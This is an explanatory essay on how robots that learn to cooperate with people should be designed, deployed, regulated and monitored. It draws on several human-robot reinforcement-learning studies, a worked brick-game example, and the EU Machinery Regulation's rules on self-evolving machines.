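*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which a robot arm tilts a tray to roll a ball into a hole. The person controls one direction of tilt and the learning agent controls the other, so neither can succeed alone. Seven people each trained an agent over 80 attempts of up to 40 seconds. The researchers then stopped the learning and had each person play with their own agent and four others trained by pilot participants and an expert.

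Three people played consistently well with their own agents. Three others did better with some of the unfamiliar agents, so their poor results came at least partly from the agents they had trained. People generally did better with agents that responded to the same situations as their own agent did. Seven people are too few to establish this firmly, and all their agents started from the same one, which the expert had partly trained. Still, a robot trained by one worker may work poorly with another.

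In the Dutch study *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm learn to hand an object to a person who was busy with a computer game. The robot could drop the object into the person's hand, let go when the person pulled, or open its hand partway for the person to take it. Six students each practised with it for 40 minutes. The robot used Q-learning, which is usually too slow for so little practice. Veldman-Loopik (2023) explains in the thesis behind the study, *A Method for Embodied Co-Learning in Interdependent Human-Robot Teams*, that splitting the handover into three phases cut the number of values to learn from 112 to 20.

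Four of the six teams settled on one way of handing over the object, though most did not become more successful within the 40 minutes. One participant realized that the robot learned by trial and error and began failing handovers on purpose to train it to wait for a pull. The robot's success rate then fell, although the participant was getting closer to what they wanted. A robot that learns only from success cannot distinguish these deliberate failures from accidental ones.

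People may also fail to notice how a robot is learning. In *Co-Learning in Hybrid Teams with Varying Robot Personalities*, Dolfin (2025) varied the handover robot's speed, stiffness, exploration and rewards. Success rates stayed about the same, but teams adopted different strategies. Participants noticed the physical differences but not the changes in exploration and rewards, so deployers cannot rely on complaints to find a badly tuned learner.

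### Learning on the job

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, placed a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and recorded more than 1,400 encounters. The robot used Thompson sampling to choose among six speaking styles, each combining one of three speeds with either short or detailed answers. The researchers ran the algorithm separately with three definitions of success: a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation of at least two turns.

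The definition of success changed what the robot learned. Fast, detailed speech was among the best styles when success meant reaching two turns, working in 70 of 117 encounters. When success meant a proper ending, it failed all eight times, and the algorithm almost stopped using it. Eight attempts are weak evidence, since a style that works 30 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 17 chance of failing eight times in a row. The study also can't show how much learning helped, because the robot learned mostly on weekdays, while the comparison without learning ran mainly on holidays, when visitors behaved differently.

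In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) tested a robot arm that learned how quickly its partner painted and which hand they used. Thirty-two people played seven rounds with each of four versions. Learning people's movements helped the robot keep its distance, and learning their speed helped it divide the work. Participants preferred the versions that learned their movements. But the researchers told participants which hand to use and how fast to paint, and the method assumes that such habits stay the same.

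### Measuring people's responses on site

None of these robots had a reason to stop cooperating, so the brick game is a better guide to the risk that a robot will stop. Suppose a deployer wants to put the brick-playing robot into two schools. With the original payoffs, steady playing is worthwhile only in a school where p, the share of children who play after seeing the robot play, is above 0.60.

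The deployer begins with a scripted robot that plays in 100 rounds at each school. These results are invented:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who played | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Likely range of p | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Robot's bricks per round from always playing | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2.7 to 3.7 |

School A is clearly above the threshold. School B could be above or below it, and narrowing its range to 0.60–0.68 would take about 550 rounds. The deployer should spread the rounds over different days and times, because weekdays and holidays in the mall differ.

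The deployer also needs to know q, the share of children who play after seeing the robot keep its bricks. Measuring q need not disadvantage any unsuspecting child. The deployer can repeat Neto and colleagues' demonstration with a staff member as the partner when the robot keeps its bricks, and then have the robot play its bricks with every child who watched.

### Choosing the reward and the algorithm

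At School A, a robot programmed to always play would earn as much as the best learner and would never experiment on anyone. Learning is useful there only in case p falls later.

At School B, learning would be more useful but harder. If p is 0.64, playing earns only 0.2 bricks a round more than keeping, and a robot needs about 144 rounds of steady playing before the typical error in its average earnings falls to 0.2 bricks. If q is 0.36, as in the original experiment, a robot that has been keeping needs eight rounds of playing to come out ahead, so a bandit should test each choice in blocks of at least eight rounds.

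Changing the game may work better than changing the algorithm. If playing together gave both players 3 extra bricks instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.50, which is below the whole likely range at School B.

The deployer could also count the child's bricks in the robot's reward. With q at 0.36, always playing then gives the higher combined total if p is above about 0.27. This change also removes the defection trap. After the robot has kept its bricks, the expected combined total is 5.52 if it plays once and 4.92 if it keeps again, so even a single trial favours playing. With children who never play, keeping still gives the higher total.

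This reward would be riskier in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, the players earn a combined 80 if both cooperate, 62 if one does and 50 if neither does. A robot that maximised the combined payoff would therefore cooperate even with someone who always defected. In this game, the deployer would do better to build in tit-for-tat or another strategy that responds to defection.

### Starting well and exploring safely

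A robot should start by cooperating, because early failures can shape what it learns. In Shafti and colleagues' pilot study, the players who ended up with worse agents had reached the goal at most once in the first 500 steps of training. The brick robot could start as if it had already played 20 rounds and averaged 4 bricks. It would then take seven rounds in a row without a brick to pull its average below 3, compared with two after only five rounds at that average. The drawback is that the robot would learn more slowly where cooperating earns less than keeping. At a school with a p of 0.4, it would go on playing for about 20 rounds and earn about 20 fewer bricks than by keeping.

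It also helps if the robot announces its plans, as people earned more when Whiting and colleagues' robot did so.

The limit on a robot's exploration should depend on how much that exploration could harm people. The handover robot explored in at least 20 per cent of its choices. Veldman-Loopik chose this level after pilots because it kept the robot adaptable but still fairly predictable. A dropped object did little harm in that task. In the brick game, the same setting would make the robot keep its bricks in one round in ten. At School A, about 150 children would lose their bricks over 2,000 rounds, compared with about six at the exploration rate that Neto and colleagues used.

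It is safer to let the robot explore only actions that everyone affected finds acceptable. Song and colleagues tried all six speaking styles themselves before visitors heard them. Cuellar and colleagues' robot explored by varying who did which job, mostly in the early rounds. When the penalty for getting close was high enough, the robot waited while the person worked nearby until it had learned which hand they used. The brick robot could similarly vary its wording or speed while always playing its bricks.

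### Freezing the robot or letting it learn

A robot that has stopped learning is easier to test and gives people something stable to adapt to. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people became 23 per cent faster over three trials with a robotic hand that shared control with them, though some of this improvement probably came from practice at the task. A robot that keeps changing may undo such progress.

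But freezing a robot's learning also preserves its mistakes. Halfway through Song and colleagues' trial with visitor ratings, detailed speech at normal speed led, but by the end short answers at the same speed had overtaken it. A frozen robot also can't respond if people change. In four of the six handover teams, the preferred strategy shifted markedly towards the end of the experiment, and the robot had to shift with it.

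A robot can get worse as it continues to learn. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested several methods for learning from people's spoken or written corrections. All the comparison methods got worse over a series of corrections because they accumulated irrelevant features of the task. The paper's own method, which can edit what it has learned, maintained its performance, so whether a robot gets worse depends partly on how its learning method is designed.

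*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes a robot that resumes training only when a virtual copy of its workspace shows a change. AI4Europe's *Coping with the variability of human feedback during interactive learning* describes an algorithm that resets its learning when a person starts rewarding different behaviour, though its designers tested it only in simulation.

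Another option is to collect experience from many robots and send improved versions back to them. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots, which averaged a 95 per cent success rate on eight tasks such as restocking groceries. Those tasks did not depend on whether people cooperated. If the two schools pooled their data and the true p was 0.55 at School B and 0.80 at the other, playing would look better at both, based on the average of 0.675. The robot at School B would then earn 2.75 bricks a round instead of 3, so each site needs its own estimate of p.

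This evidence suggests that a robot that meets many people briefly is safest if its decision to cooperate stays fixed and it learns only minor details, such as how fast to speak. A robot that works with the same few people can gain more by learning their habits, as long as it keeps a separate record for each person and someone tests major changes before it uses them.

### Legal duties for machines that keep learning

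In the European Union, the choice also has legal consequences. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and these records must be available for a year.

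An independent body has to assess a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour before sale if the system itself performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes close. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the part that learns to cooperate separate from the part that prevents injuries.

Someone who alters a machine, including its owner, can take on the manufacturer's obligations. This applies to physical or software changes that the manufacturer did not plan for and that create a new hazard requiring substantial new protection. These rules cover health and safety but don't require a robot to keep cooperating, so the deployer has to set the standard for cooperation.

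### Watching for a fall in cooperation

The deployer should track the robot's cooperation separately from people's cooperation, p. If the robot cooperates less while p stays high, the robot has probably learned something wrong. If p falls first, people's behavior has changed, and resetting the robot won't solve the problem.

At School A, the deployer could run a check after every 50 rounds in which a child has just seen the robot play. The child should play in about 40 of them. An alarm set at 32 or fewer would go off by mistake in less than 1 per cent of checks if p was still 0.80, and would catch a fall to 0.60 about three times in four. If the alarm goes off, the robot should stop learning and return to a fixed policy that the deployer has already tested at the site. At School A, that policy would be to always play, because a robot that kept its bricks as a precaution would damage its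 own reputation.

Interpreting the numbers requires an explanation from the people involved. Van Zoelen and colleagues recorded whether the person or the robot had caused each failed handover. In the last session with the participant who was failing on purpose, the share of failures attributed to the robot fell, so the robot seemed to be improving, and only the interview revealed the real reason for the drop.

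The deployer should measure p and q again once the robot is no longer new. The handover study lasted 40 minutes per person and the mall trial 12 days, so neither shows when people's responses settle, but it is reasonable to measure after a few weeks and again whenever many of the people change. A fall in p can matter at one site and not at another. If p dropped by ten percentage points at both schools, always playing would still earn 3.5 bricks a round at School A but only 2.7 at School B. If q dropped from 0.36 to 0.10, the defection trap would return even for a robot that counted the children's bricks, because playing once after a defection would bring a combined 3.7 bricks, while keeping would bring 5.7.
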